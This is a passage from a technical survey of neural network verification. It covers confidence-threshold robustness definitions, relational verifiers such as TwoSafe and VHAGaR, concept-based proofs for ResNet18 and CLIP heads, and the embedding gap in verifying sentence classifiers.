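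A query can also contain several networks. The declaration "equal-to" marks two of them as copies of the same file, which is useful for properties about pairs of inputs. "Isomorphic-to" marks networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a model before and after retraining. The verifier can then reuse bounds from one network for the other. All main-track benchmarks in 2026 came with a version 2.0 file. Four benchmarks in the smaller extended track existed only in version 2.0, and two of these compared copies or variants of the ACAS Xu networks.

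## Properties about confidence and about pairs of inputs

People who deploy a classifier often act on a prediction only if its confidence exceeds some threshold τ, and send the other cases to a person. They want a proof that covers the predictions they act on. Confidence comes from the nonlinear softmax function, but most verifiers require linear constraints on the scores, so the threshold has to be restated as a condition on the margin between scores.

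### From a threshold to a margin

Let m be the margin of the predicted class c in a network with n classes. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(s_c) gives

p_c = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(s_j − s_c)), with the sum over all classes j ≠ c.

The runner-up adds exp(−m) to the sum, and each of the remaining n − 2 classes adds something between 0 and exp(−m). So

1 / (1 + (n − 1)exp(−m)) ≤ p_c ≤ 1 / (1 + exp(−m)).

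Solving each side for m gives two conditions:

- if the confidence is at least τ, then m ≥ ln(τ/(1 − τ))
- if m ≥ ln((n − 1)τ/(1 − τ)), then the confidence is at least τ

With n classes, the bounds differ by ln(n − 1), so with two classes they are equal and the confidence exceeds τ exactly when the margin exceeds ln(τ/(1 − τ)).

| Threshold τ | Necessary margin (exact for two classes) | Sufficient margin, five classes | Sufficient margin, ten classes |
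|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 1.79 | 2.60 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 2.48 | 3.30 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 3.58 | 4.39 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 5.98 | 6.79 |

The margin threshold depends on whether the confidence bound is an assumption of the property or its conclusion. Suppose that a ten-class network must satisfy some rule whenever its confidence is at least 0.9. The verifier should then check the rule wherever the margin is at least 2.20, because every prediction with that confidence has at least that margin. To prove that the confidence is at least 0.9 throughout a region, the verifier has to show that the margin is at least 4.39 there. Swapping the two thresholds would make either proof unsound.

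The drawback of using the necessary condition is that it also admits less confident predictions, on which the rule may fail. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Revisiting Differential Verification* how low the confidence of these predictions can be. For ten classes and τ = 0.9, the lowest possible confidence is 0.5. At τ = 0.99 it is 0.92, and the difference from τ vanishes as τ approaches 1.

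In the running example, the margin of "truck" is w_1 − w_2. Its smallest value on the minimum-to-maximum box is 0.5, at (2, 1.5). There are only two classes, so the confidence is at least 1/(1 + exp(−0.5)), or about 0.62, everywhere in the box.

A confidence threshold can also make a failed concept property hold. The property predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears failed on this box at (2, 1.5), the point with the lowest confidence. Conspec has no predicate for confidence, but replacing the 0 in the linear program's class constraint with t requires a margin of at least t. For t between 0.5 and 2.5, the smallest value of 0.4w_1 − 0.8w_2 is then 0.4t − 0.6, which is positive once t exceeds 1.5, equivalent to a confidence of 0.818. The property therefore holds for every point that the head classifies as a truck with a confidence of at least 0.82. But the truck at (2, 0.5) has a confidence just below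 0.82, so the guarantee no longer covers it. At τ = 0.9, the guarantee covers only one of the three trucks.

### Why close inputs cannot always share a class

Local robustness concerns the neighbourhood of one chosen input. The obvious way to extend it to a whole region X is to require that any two close inputs receive the same class:

for all x, y in X: if |x_i − y_i| ≤ ε in every coordinate i, then class(x) = class(y).

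No classifier that uses more than one class on a box can satisfy this property. If it calls one input a truck and another a car, we can place points along the straight line between them, each within ε of the next. The property requires every neighbouring pair to share a class, so the two ends would have to share one too. This argument works for any ε above zero, however well the classifier is trained.

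The minimum-to-maximum box avoids the problem because the head predicts "truck" everywhere in it. The larger box of mean ± 2σ also contains points that the head classifies as cars. For example, the head classifies (1.60, 1.55) as a truck and (1.55, 1.60) as a car, although the two points differ by only 0.05 in each coordinate.

Some earlier work on fairness avoided the difficulty by splitting the inputs on a categorical feature and comparing only inputs within the same part. That doesn't help when all features are continuous, as they are for embeddings.

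A better approach is to require stability only of confident predictions. At a boundary between two classes, the two highest scores are equal, so neither class can have a confidence above 0.5. The scores of a ReLU network change continuously and at a limited rate, so an input with a large margin must lie some distance from any boundary. If a move of ε can change the margin by at most 0.2, an input with a margin above 0.2 keeps its class after any such move.

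### Three definitions of global robustness

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, state the requirement in terms of the margin, which they call "class confidence". A classifier is δ-globally robust for a class c under a perturbation P if

for all x and all allowed amounts e of the perturbation: margin_c(x) ≥ δ ⇒ class(P(x, e)) = c.

P can be a change of up to ε per pixel, a change in brightness, a shift of the image or a black patch. A targeted version of the property is for users who can tolerate a dog being classified as a cat but not as a truck. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen look for the smallest δ for which the property holds, rather than fixing δ in advance.

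For a linear head, changing each coordinate by up to ε changes the difference between the scores of c and k by at most ε times the sum of |a_c,i − a_k,i| over all dimensions i, where a_c and a_k are the weight vectors of the two classes. The largest of these bounds over all k is a δ that is always large enough. In the running example the sum is 2, so with ε = 0.1 every truck with a margin above 0.2, or a confidence above 0.55, keeps its class. For ResNet18 the sum has 512 terms, so tiny changes to many coordinates can add up to a large change in the score difference.

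Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, use the softmax confidence instead:

for all x, y: |x_i − y_i| ≤ ε for every i, and conf(x) > τ ⇒ class(x) = class(y).

This form is asymmetric because the network has to be confident only on x. It covers all classes at once. A network that is δ-globally robust for every class, with δ = ln(τ/(1 − τ)) and the same ε, satisfies it.

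Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, found that the asymmetric form can be too strict and proposed a symmetric one:

for all x, y: |x_i − y_i| ≤ ε for every i, conf(x) > τ and conf(y) > τ ⇒ class(x) = class(y).

The asymmetric form requires every confident input to be more than ε away from any input of another class. The symmetric form requires this distance only between confident inputs of different classes, so any network that satisfies the asymmetric form also satisfies the symmetric one at the same ε and τ.

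The 2026 paper shows with a one-dimensional network that the converse is false. The network outputs the scores x and 0, so it predicts class 0 when x ≥ 0 and class 1 otherwise, with margin |x|. With τ = 0.75, a prediction is confident if |x| exceeds ln 3 (about 1.10). Confident inputs of different classes are more than 2 ln 3 (about 2.20) apart, so the symmetric property holds for ε = 1.5. The asymmetric property fails for this ε because the network confidently assigns x = 1.1 to class 0 but assigns y = −0.4, exactly 1.5 away, to class 1 with a confidence of 0.60. At this τ, the asymmetric property holds only for ε up to about 1.10.

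Athavale and colleagues argue that such a pair is harmless if the system rejects unconfident predictions. Someone who perturbs a picture that the network confidently classifies as a dog until it answers "cat" at 60% confidence only triggers a manual check. This is convincing when the attacker starts from a confident input, but an attacker can also start from an unconfident one. A change of 1.5 moves the input −0.4, which the system would have sent to a person, to 1.1, where the system accepts the answer 0 without a check. The symmetric property allows this change, which the asymmetric property forbids. The stricter asymmetric property therefore seems preferable where an attacker can choose which inputs to alter, while the symmetric one may be enough against random noise in inputs that are normally clear.

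### Running the network against itself

A counterexample to any of these definitions consists of two runs of the network. Researchers call such properties 2-safety properties, and an ordinary verifier, which reasons about one run, can't check them directly. Self-composition gets around this by placing two copies of the network side by side and treating them as one larger network,

(x, y) ↦ (f(x), f(y)).

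Constraints on the joint input require x and y to be within ε of each other, and constraints on the joint output require the first copy to be confident and the second to predict another class. If no joint input satisfies all these constraints, the property holds.

Athavale and colleagues (2024) built such products for the verifier Marabou. Marabou does not support softmax, so they bounded the confidence from both sides by a sigmoid of the margin and approximated the sigmoid with 35 straight segments. The bounds are exact for two classes, except for the approximation error, but can be 0.17 apart for three classes, 0.33 for five and 0.5 for ten. This gap restricted the method to networks with few classes.

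One of the tested networks classifies applicants for credit in Germany as good or bad risks. Marabou found counterexamples to robustness for confidence thresholds below 0.7 and proved robustness for thresholds above 0.75, even for large ε. A binary search for the lowest threshold at which Marabou could prove robustness took 45 seconds.

The same definition covers fairness if x and y must differ in a sensitive attribute, such as gender, and be close in everything else. Athavale and colleagues tested this on a network trained on data from COMPAS, a commercial tool that judges and parole officers use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. They proved that a change of ethnicity never alters a prediction with a confidence above 0.999. The proof took almost three hours. They also found a prediction with a confidence of 0.969 that does change. Whether predictions with confidences between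 those two values can change remains undecided. The proof is correct, but describing the network only as "globally fair above a threshold" would be badly misleading.

Self-composition doubles the number of neurons, which squares the maximum number of on-off patterns, from 2¹²⁸ to 2²⁵⁶ for a safeNLP head. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen reduce this number in their tool VHAGaR by working out which neurons must behave alike in both copies. For instance, if the perturbation blackens one pixel, every neuron that doesn't depend on that pixel has the same value in both copies, so one on-off variable is enough for both.

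VHAGaR uses integer programming to find the largest margin at which some input can still change class, and the smallest robust δ lies just above it. The solver narrows an interval around this value, so it can report a partial result at any time. To get a good lower bound early, VHAGaR starts from a large group of inputs with different margins and uses an attack to push them towards higher margins while keeping them vulnerable. On small image classifiers with a limit of three hours, the remaining interval averaged 1.9 wide, compared with 154.7 for Marabou. One test checked whether a black 3 × 3 patch in the middle of a handwritten 2 could make the network classify it as a 3. VHAGaR found the exact bound, while Marabou's interval was still 86.6 wide.

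### Tracking the difference between two runs

Analyzing two copies of the network separately also gives loose bounds. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives h in one run and h′ in the other, both between −1 and 1, and the two differ by at most 0.2. A ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so the outputs also differ by at most 0.2. But a verifier that propagates a zonotope through each copy replaces the outputs with 0.5h + 0.25 and 0.5h′ + 0.25, each with its own error of up to 0.25 in either direction. When it subtracts one from the other, it can only bound the difference by 0.1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.6.

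Teuber and colleagues avoid this by propagating a third zonotope, which encloses the difference itself, through the network alongside the other two. In the example, this gives the correct bound of 0.2. They developed the method to compare a network with a pruned copy on the same input.

They also explain why a confidence threshold makes these bounds useful. Suppose the margins in two runs differ by at most 0.5. If we know only that the first margin is positive, the second could be as low as −0.5, so the class could differ. If the first margin is at least 2.20, the second is at least 1.70 and the class is the same. Tracking the difference slowed verification when Teuber and colleagues required equal classes everywhere, but it made some proofs up to 677 times faster with a confidence threshold of 0.99.

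Global robustness compares two runs of the same network on different inputs. The verifier must start from a zonotope that contains every pair of inputs within ε of each other, and preferably no other pairs. Athavale and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem with a one-dimensional input between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1. As before, each β is a number between −1 and 1.

- If both inputs are 0.5 + 0.5β_1, they are always equal. The analysis misses pairs such as 0 and 0.1 and is unsound.
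- If they are 0.5 + 0.5β_1 and 0.5 + 0.5β_2, they can differ by 1, which is ten times too much.
- If the second is the first plus 0.1β_2, it can range from −0.1 to 1.1, and the verifier may report counterexamples outside the allowed inputs.

Their solution, the differential halo zonotope, gives the two inputs a common point and lets each move away from it by half of ε:

x = 0.5 + 0.45β_1 + 0.05β_2
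y = 0.5 + 0.45β_1 + 0.05β_3
x − y = 0.05β_2 − 0.05β_3

The common point lies between 0.05 and 0.95, so x and y stay between 0 and 1 and differ by at most 0.1. Conversely, every allowed pair has such a point. For the pair 0 and 0.1, the point is 0.05, with β_1 = −1, β_2 = −1 and β_3 = 1. Athavale and colleagues used Isabelle, a proof assistant, to check the proof that this encoding is exact. With several inputs, the verifier uses a separate triple of β values for each input.

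After the zonotopes have passed through the network, TwoSafe solves linear programs for the pairs of different classes j and k to check whether j can have the highest score in the first run, by at least ln(τ/(1 − τ)), while k has the highest score in the second. For the symmetric property k must also lead by at least that amount, and for the asymmetric property any lead is enough. If no program has a solution, the property holds. If one does, TwoSafe runs the network on the pair of inputs from that solution to check whether it is a real counterexample. If it isn't, TwoSafe splits the problem.

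TwoSafe halves the range of a β. Splitting β_1 gives one part with inputs from 0 to 0.55 and another with inputs from 0.45 to 1. These parts overlap, so TwoSafe still compares pairs such as 0.49 and 0.51. Cutting the input range itself at 0.5 and checking each half would be unsound, because it would miss pairs on either side of the cut.

### What TwoSafe proved

The 2026 evaluation used four networks and limited each query to two hours. Law predicts whether law students will pass the bar exam, LHC classifies particles at CERN, ACAS Xu is one of the collision-avoidance networks, and HAR recognises activities such as walking from wearable sensors. The table gives the lowest tested threshold that TwoSafe proved in each case.

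| Network | Inputs | ReLU neurons | ε | Asymmetric: lowest τ proved | Symmetric: lowest τ proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.6 (1.5 s) | 0.6 (2.0 s) |
| LHC | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 (0.7 s) | 0.8 (58 s) |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300, in six layers of 50 | 0.001 | 0.7 (6,742 s) | 0.6 (6,914 s) |
| HAR | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 (1.4 s) | 0.6 (11 s) |
| HAR | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 (2.5 s) | 0.9 (11 s) |

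Across 20 combinations of network, ε and τ, TwoSafe proved the asymmetric property in 12 and the symmetric one in 15. It found one counterexample, to the symmetric property for HAR at ε = 0.01 and τ = 0.6, and ran out of time or memory in the other cases. These counts overstate the breadth of the results because a proof at one threshold covers all higher ones. For example, the five proofs for HAR at ε = 0.001 all follow from the one at τ = 0.6.

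The 2024 method proved only the two Law queries. On the other networks it ran out of time or memory, or reported spurious counterexamples caused by its loose bounds on softmax. Athavale and colleagues give its previous limit as 15 ReLU neurons, so the new tool handles networks more than ten times as large.

Size alone doesn't explain the running times. HAR has the most inputs and neurons, but its proofs needed no splits, while the symmetric proof for ACAS Xu at τ = 0.6 needed 168,798. Depth is probably one reason, because the errors grow with each layer. Another may be that the HAR network's developers trained it with a penalty on large weights, which tends to make verification easier.

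The values of ε are also small. HAR's inputs range from −1 to 1, so an ε of 0.01 is 0.5% of the range. For ACAS Xu, "global" refers to a slice of the input space in which three of the five inputs hardly vary.

None of these networks takes embeddings as input, but the definitions also apply to a head if x and y are embeddings. The safeNLP heads are a suitable size too, with far fewer inputs and neurons than HAR. A proof for the head would guarantee that close embeddings get the same class, but not that the encoder gives similar images close embeddings. The attacks on ResNet18 by Hu and colleagues suggest that the encoder often doesn't.

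Larger networks are within reach if the region is smaller. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, tested networks with up to 9,518 neurons. For images, both inputs had to lie in a box around one chosen picture, at most 12/256 from it in every pixel, so the result is closer to local robustness. Their property also differs, as it limits how far one output score can change:

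for all x, y in the box: |x_i − y_i| ≤ ε for every i ⇒ |f(x)_k − f(y)_k| ≤ δ.

If each score k changes by at most δ, no margin can change by more than 2δ, so any input with a margin larger than 2δ keeps its class.

The tool SABRE splits each problem into cases by whether a neuron's input is larger in the first run or the second, instead of by whether the neuron is on or off. An existing method without splitting solved 115 of the 817 problems, and SABRE solved another 204. About 60% remained unsolved, with time limits between seven minutes and two hours. Splitting on single neurons worked better for the CIFAR-10 network, where it solved up to 31 additional problems, compared with 23 for SABRE.

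### Confident and wrong

All of these properties compare the network's outputs with one another, not with the correct class. If a network is 99% confident that a horse is a truck, the asymmetric property requires it to classify every nearby input as a truck too. The German credit network is globally robust above a confidence of 0.75, yet only 71% of its predictions are correct.

High confidence would be good evidence of correctness if the network were well calibrated, meaning that it is right about 90% of the time when its confidence is 0.9. Athavale and colleagues regard calibration as a separate problem with its own methods. This is reasonable, but it makes the threshold in a proof hard to interpret on its own. Halving all the scores of a two-class network changes no prediction but lowers a confidence of 0.9 to 0.75. A proof that the original network is robust wherever its confidence exceeds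 0.9 is then also a proof that the new network is robust wherever its confidence exceeds 0.75. The second claim sounds stronger because its threshold is lower, but both cover the same inputs.

Shrinking the scores further can leave no input that reaches the threshold. The property then holds for any network, however fragile, and the guarantee is empty. The margin version can also be empty, as Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen show with a perturbation that may change every pixel to any value. The smallest robust δ is then just above the highest margin the network reaches, so the guarantee covers no input.

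A proof should therefore come with at least one input that exceeds the threshold, and preferably with the share of real inputs that do. TwoSafe tests the centres of its zonotopes to find such inputs. It found sufficiently confident inputs for every network except ACAS Xu, so the ACAS Xu proofs that took almost two hours may hold only because no input exceeds the threshold.

Good calibration would only partly answer the objection. Developers measure calibration as an average over a set of real inputs, and a network can be right on 90% of those and still be confidently wrong about a particular kind of truck. Points of a box that no real input produces have no correct class, so nobody can calibrate the network's confidence there.

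## What was found for an image classifier and for CLIP

At the 7th Symposium on AI Verification in 2024, Mangal and colleagues presented verification results for ResNet18 and CLIP as classifiers of RIVAL10 photographs. The results cover properties of the form predict(c) ⇒ con1 > con2 for trucks and cars.

The experiments favoured both networks by using only predicates that hold on more than 95% of the training images. Mangal and colleagues also tried rules that constrain the prediction, such as hasCon(ears) ⇒ ¬predict(truck), but left out the results for lack of space.

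### ResNet18

For each property and box, Mangal and colleagues report ε, the size of the worst violation that the solver SCIP found.

| Region | Boxes for truck | Boxes for car | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1: all images predicted as the class | 1 | 1 | highest |
| A2: correctly classified images only | 1 | 1 | lower than in A1 for every property |
| A3: one box per neuron pattern | 11 | 10 | lower overall than in A1 and A2 |

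Every A3 box lies inside the A1 box of its class, so A3's violations could not have been larger than A1's. Mangal and colleagues take the lower values for A3 as a sign that its boxes capture more precisely the inputs on which the network behaves correctly. They may be right, but the values don't show this, since a smaller box inside the A1 box can't have larger violations wherever it is placed.

In the three A3 boxes drawn around a single image, ε was 0 for every property. This presumably means that SCIP found no violation, because if 0 were the actual gap between the two concepts, they would have to tie in every property.

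The remaining A3 boxes differ in which properties they satisfy and violate. Mangal and colleagues suggest that each box corresponds to a different scenario with its own profile of concepts. Trucks seen from the side and from the front might well differ in this way, but small groups of images also differ by chance. Distinguishing these explanations would require looking at the images in each box. Their plots show ε for each property but not the number of proofs, and they conclude that properties hold only in small regions.

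Among the truck properties, rectangular > patterned had the lowest ε, and wheels > coloured eyes had a high one. Mangal and colleagues infer that the first predicate is likely to hold when ResNet18 predicts "truck" and that the second is less likely to. They confuse the worst case with the typical case, because ε describes only one extreme point of the box. Both predicates passed the 95% filter, so both hold for nearly all real trucks.

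The ranking may also reflect the wording of the concepts. The violation can't exceed the length of the embedding times the distance between the two concept vectors, ‖q_1 − q_2‖. If the cosine similarity of the concept vectors falls from 0.9 to 0.7, that distance rises from 0.45 to 0.77, which allows violations 1.7 times as large. "Rectangular" and "patterned" are both adjectives that describe surfaces and shapes, so their captions may have similar embeddings.

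RIVAL10 has about 2,100 training images per class, so a property can pass the 95% filter even if around 100 photographs of trucks violate it. If ResNet18 predicts "truck" for even one of these and the photograph helped to set the bounds of a box, the property is false on that box and the photograph is a genuine counterexample. The solver may still return a stranger point, because it looks for the worst violation. Evaluating each property on the photographs used to set each box's bounds would show which failures occur on real photographs, which the values of ε alone don't show, and this wouldn't require a solver.

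### CLIP

The second experiment checked 69 properties for CLIP, 37 for trucks and 32 for cars, on the boxes of mean ± γσ. SCIP found a counterexample in every case, even on the smallest boxes.

The violations were around 0.3 at γ = 0.25 and about 6 at γ = 2. These numbers are hard to interpret because each is a difference between two cosine similarities multiplied by the length of the image embedding. Two cosine similarities can differ by at most 2, so a violation of 6 means the length must be at least 3.

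We can estimate the actual lengths from measurements in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (Levi and Gilboa, 2024). They used a slightly different CLIP model, also with 512 dimensions, and the validation images of MS-COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs. Their figures imply that a typical embedding has a length of about 10.4 and the mean embedding has a length of 7.1. If the RIVAL10 embeddings are similar, a violation of 0.3 near the mean means that the cosines differ by 0.03 or 0.04. No point in the box for γ = 2 could then have a length above about 23, so a violation of 6 means that the cosines differ by at least 0.26.

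How large is that compared with real images? While the class constraints don't interfere, ε grows in a straight line with γ, as it did in the running example. A line through the two reported values is

ε ≈ 3.26γ − 0.51.

At the mean embedding (γ = 0), a typical property therefore holds with con1 ahead by about 0.51, and it would still hold on boxes up to γ ≈ 0.16. Both numbers are somewhat higher if the class constraints limited ε at γ = 2.

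The lead at the mean embedding equals the average lead over the training images, because the lead is linear in the embedding. More than 95% of those images have a positive lead, so if the leads follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is at most 0.31. The worst point at γ = 0.25 is about 2.6 standard deviations below the average, and perhaps one real image in 200 would have a lead that low. The worst point at γ = 2 is about 21 standard deviations below. These are rough estimates from two rounded numbers, but the difference between the two points would still be large even if the estimates were considerably off.

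### Unreal points

Mangal and colleagues write that violations may reveal real problems in the model or the specifications, but that they often found the cause to be "noise" in the region, meaning points unlike any real input. The estimate above supports this explanation for CLIP at γ = 2, because no plausible photograph of a truck would reverse the order of two concepts so drastically.

The smaller boxes avoid such extremes, but there is good evidence that they contain no real images, as suspected earlier. Levi and Gilboa found that CLIP's image embeddings lie in a thin shell around their mean, with none near the mean. In MS-COCO, their distance from the mean averages 7.59, with a standard deviation of 0.44. A box with γ = 0.25 around that mean would extend at most 1.9 from it, about 13 standard deviations short of the average distance. With γ = 1, only the corners would reach the shell.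 The embeddings of cars alone probably form a smaller shell, but the boxes for cars shrink in the same proportion.

So the small boxes cover the empty middle of the shell, while the large one extends far beyond the embeddings of any plausible photograph. This problem comes from using axis-aligned boxes around a mean, and it would affect a perfect classifier as much as a bad one.

Mangal and colleagues generated recognisable cars from the mean embedding, which gives the regions some support. This worked even though the mean lies in the hollow, probably because CLIP compares directions and the mean points in a sensible one. But the violations occur elsewhere in the box, so generating images from the counterexamples that SCIP returned would be more informative. The failures would deserve attention if these images looked like ordinary trucks, but one could set them aside with more confidence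 if the images showed nothing recognisable.

### Faulty properties

A property can also fail because CLIP measures the concept badly. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a test of whether CLIP's score responds to a concept visible in the image or merely to one associated with the image's class. On average, the scores did not reliably separate images with the concept from images without it.

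This weakness probably makes the truck properties too easy to satisfy. If "wheels" scores highly for anything that resembles a truck, then wheels > ears holds even when the wheels are out of view. The property would then mean little more than that images classified as trucks resemble trucks, which is much less than Mangal and colleagues mean by the "right" reasons. So this weakness doesn't explain many of the counterexamples, but it does mean that a proof would show less.

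Hu and colleagues found that the accuracy of the same CLIP model fell to 14.8% when they perturbed the brightness of images. Concept scores for such images are probably no better than the classifications.

### Faulty networks

ResNet18 misclassifies 163 of the 5,000 test photographs, and CLIP classifies 145 of those correctly. Hu and colleagues traced these 145 errors by classifying the mapped embeddings with CLIP's captions, as they did for attacked images. They attributed the error to the head in the 84 cases where this gave the right class, and to the encoder in the other 61.

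They tested this method by damaging the network. After they randomised a few neurons in every convolutional layer of the encoder, the method attributed 4,271 errors to the encoder and 405 to the head. After they randomised weights in the head, it attributed 101 to the encoder and 4,571 to the head. But when they damaged only one block in the middle of the encoder, it wrongly attributed 3,064 of 4,247 errors to the head, so the split of 61 to 84 is only approximate.

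Even so, it suggests that the head makes a fair share of the ordinary mistakes, which is encouraging for a method that verifies only the head. But the properties of Mangal and colleagues can't detect most of these mistakes. If the head classifies a truck as a ship, every property for trucks holds automatically. The image could violate a property for ships only if the concepts in its embedding are in an unexpected order for a ship. Rules with the prediction on the right-hand side would address missed trucks directly, but they have no published results.

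Hu and colleagues also compared missed trucks with correctly classified ones. For the eight trucks missed because of the encoder, ten of the 72 truck predicates held 25 to 45 percentage points more or less often than for correctly classified trucks. Eight of these ten predicates involve wheels or text. This points to a real weakness, but with so few photographs, a 25-point difference amounts to two images. For the 14 trucks missed because of the head, only wheels > wings and text > tail differed by more than 20 points.

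None of this establishes that the counterexamples from SCIP come from the same faults. Judging their causes would first require checking each property on the photographs. Without that check, the large violations look like products of the boxes, while the small ones could have any of the three causes.

### Proofs for very large models

Mangal and colleagues conclude from their results that "proofs are possible even for very large models such as ResNet or CLIP". Their CLIP experiment does not show this, because it produced only counterexamples. They obtained proofs for ResNet18 in small regions, but these were about the head and the map into CLIP's space, not about the encoder.

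CLIP's image encoder has about 86 million parameters, while the classifier that SCIP analysed consists of ten caption embeddings with 512 numbers each, or 5,120 numbers in total. The method scales because the calculation doesn't include the encoder, so an encoder a hundred times larger that also produced 512 numbers would not make the linear program harder to solve.

A proof for the head still covers the whole network on any image whose embedding lies in the region. But no one has shown that the boxes contain the embeddings of all truck images, or of any image set larger than the sample used to construct them.

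Mangal and colleagues compare their proofs in small regions to local robustness proofs. The comparison is fair in terms of size, but a local robustness proof for a complete network covers a set of images that we can describe, such as every picture within 2/255 of a given photograph. A small box of embeddings has no such description. Two photographs that look alike to a person may have embeddings on different sides of its boundary.

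### Later work

The follow-up studies by members of the same group have moved away from proofs over boxes. Hu and colleagues used statistics from test images instead. They acknowledge that one model and one dataset are not enough to generalise from, and the same limitation applies to the original proofs.

Canizales and colleagues extended the analysis to VGG19 and to EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, with vocabularies of 150 to 300 concepts instead of 18. They started from one photograph and searched for the smallest sets of concepts that preserve the prediction when every other concept is erased, and for the smallest sets whose erasure changes it. A few short explanations of this kind covered most of the images on which a network behaved in the same way.

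This replaces the infinitely many points of a box with a finite list of altered embeddings, all derived from a real image. The list is still far too long to check, since 300 concepts have 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Canizales and colleagues therefore assume that restoring an erased concept never switches the head's output from its original prediction to another class, which reduces each check to a single run of the head. The guarantee depends on this assumption, which they support with experiments but do not prove.

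Altered embeddings can be unrealistic too. One of the erasure methods first rebuilds the embedding from a few concepts. For VGG19, this step often changed the prediction before the method had erased anything, and Canizales and colleagues dropped it for that network.

*Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025) proposes using the map into CLIP's space to explain, test and monitor the vision systems of autonomous vehicles and aircraft. The paper presents research ideas and no new proofs. One of its examples is again a network that predicts "truck", and the user checks whether the network also detects "metallic" and "rectangular".

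## What was found for text classifiers

The experiments on ResNet18 and CLIP did not show how many new photographs the boxes contain. Casadio and colleagues tried to measure the equivalent for text. They counted the boxes for which a verifier could complete a proof, and the further sentences whose embeddings fell inside the boxes. Kezins and colleagues later checked boxes around toxic prompts in three filters, the largest of which was built on a language model with eight billion parameters.

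### The embedding gap

Most vectors in an embedding space are not the embedding of any sentence, so nobody can translate a verifier's counterexample back into words or list the sentences that a proof about a box covers. Casadio and colleagues call this the embedding gap. They also use the term when an encoder places sentences with different meanings close together. For example, when they asked the chatbot Vicuna to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", one result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the listener is a robot. If the embedding of this sentence lies in a box that the network provably classifies as robot questions, the network is certain to misclassify it.

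They propose to report three numbers for a set of regions S_1, …, S_l:

- Verifiability is the share of the regions that a verifier proves.
- Generalisability is the share of a set V of embedded sentences that lie in at least one region, |V ∩ (S_1 ∪ … ∪ S_l)| / |V|. V consists of rewordings that should belong to the regions' class.
- Embedding error is the share of the regions that contain at least one sentence of another class.

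Suppose a verifier proves 80 of 100 boxes (80%), 30 of 200 new rewordings fall inside the proved boxes (15%), and one of the 100 boxes also contains a sentence of the wrong class (an embedding error of 1%). Embedding error counts boxes, so a box with fifty sentences of the wrong class raises it no more than a box with one.

### Small cubes and boxes built from rewordings

The robot dataset has 6,800 sentences. Half are questions that a chatbot should answer by saying it isn't human, including some ambiguous ones that Casadio and colleagues added to be safe. The medical dataset has 2,917 queries. About half are medical, and a chatbot may need to recognise these so that it can decline to give advice. The encoder is Sentence-BERT, and the heads correctly classify 93.6% of the robot test sentences and 94.5% of the medical ones.

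Casadio and colleagues drew regions only around the positive sentences, because the negative class contains every other sentence, and these have no common meaning. They checked the regions with ERAN, an incomplete verifier, and with Marabou, a complete one. The last column of the table gives the share of new rewordings that lie inside the regions.

| Questions | Regions | Proved by ERAN | Proved by Marabou | New rewordings inside |
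|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | cubes, ε = 0.005 | 88.7% | no figure | 1.95% |
| Robot | cubes, ε = 0.05 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 38.5% |
| Robot | boxes around word-level rewordings | 1.8% | 11.7% | 47.7% |
| Robot | one box for the whole class, shrunk | 0.0% | no figure | 50.9% |
| Medical | cubes, ε = 0.005 | 97.9% | no figure | 0.09% |
| Medical | cubes, ε = 0.05 | 5.0% | 38.0% | 28.5% |
| Medical | boxes around machine-written rewordings | 50.1% | 61.6% | 28.7% |
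| Medical | one box for the whole class, shrunk | 0.0% | no figure | 37.1% |

The smallest cubes are easy to verify but contain very few rewordings. The 989 cubes around medical queries contain ten of the 11,209. Casadio had already called such results "mathematically sound but pragmatically useless" in *ANTONIO*, since they give no more assurance than measuring the network's accuracy.

Boxes built from rewordings do better than the larger cubes, which have a similar volume. For robot questions, Marabou verifies more than six times as many boxes as larger cubes, and the boxes contain more of the new rewordings. For medical queries, the boxes enclose paraphrases from Polyjuice, a rewording program based on GPT-2. Marabou also verifies more of these boxes than of the larger cubes, but they contain only 28 more of the new rewordings. For both kinds of text, it verifies a much smaller share of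 the boxes than of the smallest cubes.

The last column counts rewordings inside regions of each kind, whether or not a verifier proved those regions, which is why the box around the whole class has the highest value even though it fails verification. Casadio and colleagues describe the 47.7% as the share inside verified boxes, but Marabou had verified only 11.7% of the boxes.

The rewordings are also less new than they sound, because the programs that produced them applied much the same rules to the same training sentences from which the boxes come. Of the eleven rules for robot questions, those for negation, verb tense and singular or plural allow few different results in a short sentence. For example, "Are you a robot?" has only one verb to put into the past tense, so the "new" rewording would be the same one that helped to set the bounds of the box. A fairer test would count how many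 questions from the separate test set fall inside proved boxes, but the tables do not include this number.

### Training the head on the boxes

A network that makes mistakes near its training sentences cannot pass verification there, so Casadio and colleagues retrained the heads in two ways. Data augmentation adds the rewordings to the training set. Adversarial training searches each box for the point with the highest training error. It starts at a point in the box and computes the direction in which the error grows fastest. It then takes a step in that direction, longer in dimensions where the box is wider, and moves back into the box if the step leads outside. After several steps, it trains the head to classify the resulting point correctly.

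The table shows how many boxes Marabou then proved. It covers the word-level boxes for robot questions and the Polyjuice boxes for medical queries.

| Training of the head | Robot boxes proved | Robot test accuracy | Medical boxes proved | Medical test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.7% | 93.6% | 61.6% | 94.5% |
| Added rewordings | 11.3% | 94.6% | 38.2% | 93.2% |
| Adversarial, on cubes with ε = 0.05 | 41.9% | 92.2% | 66.2% | 95.0% |
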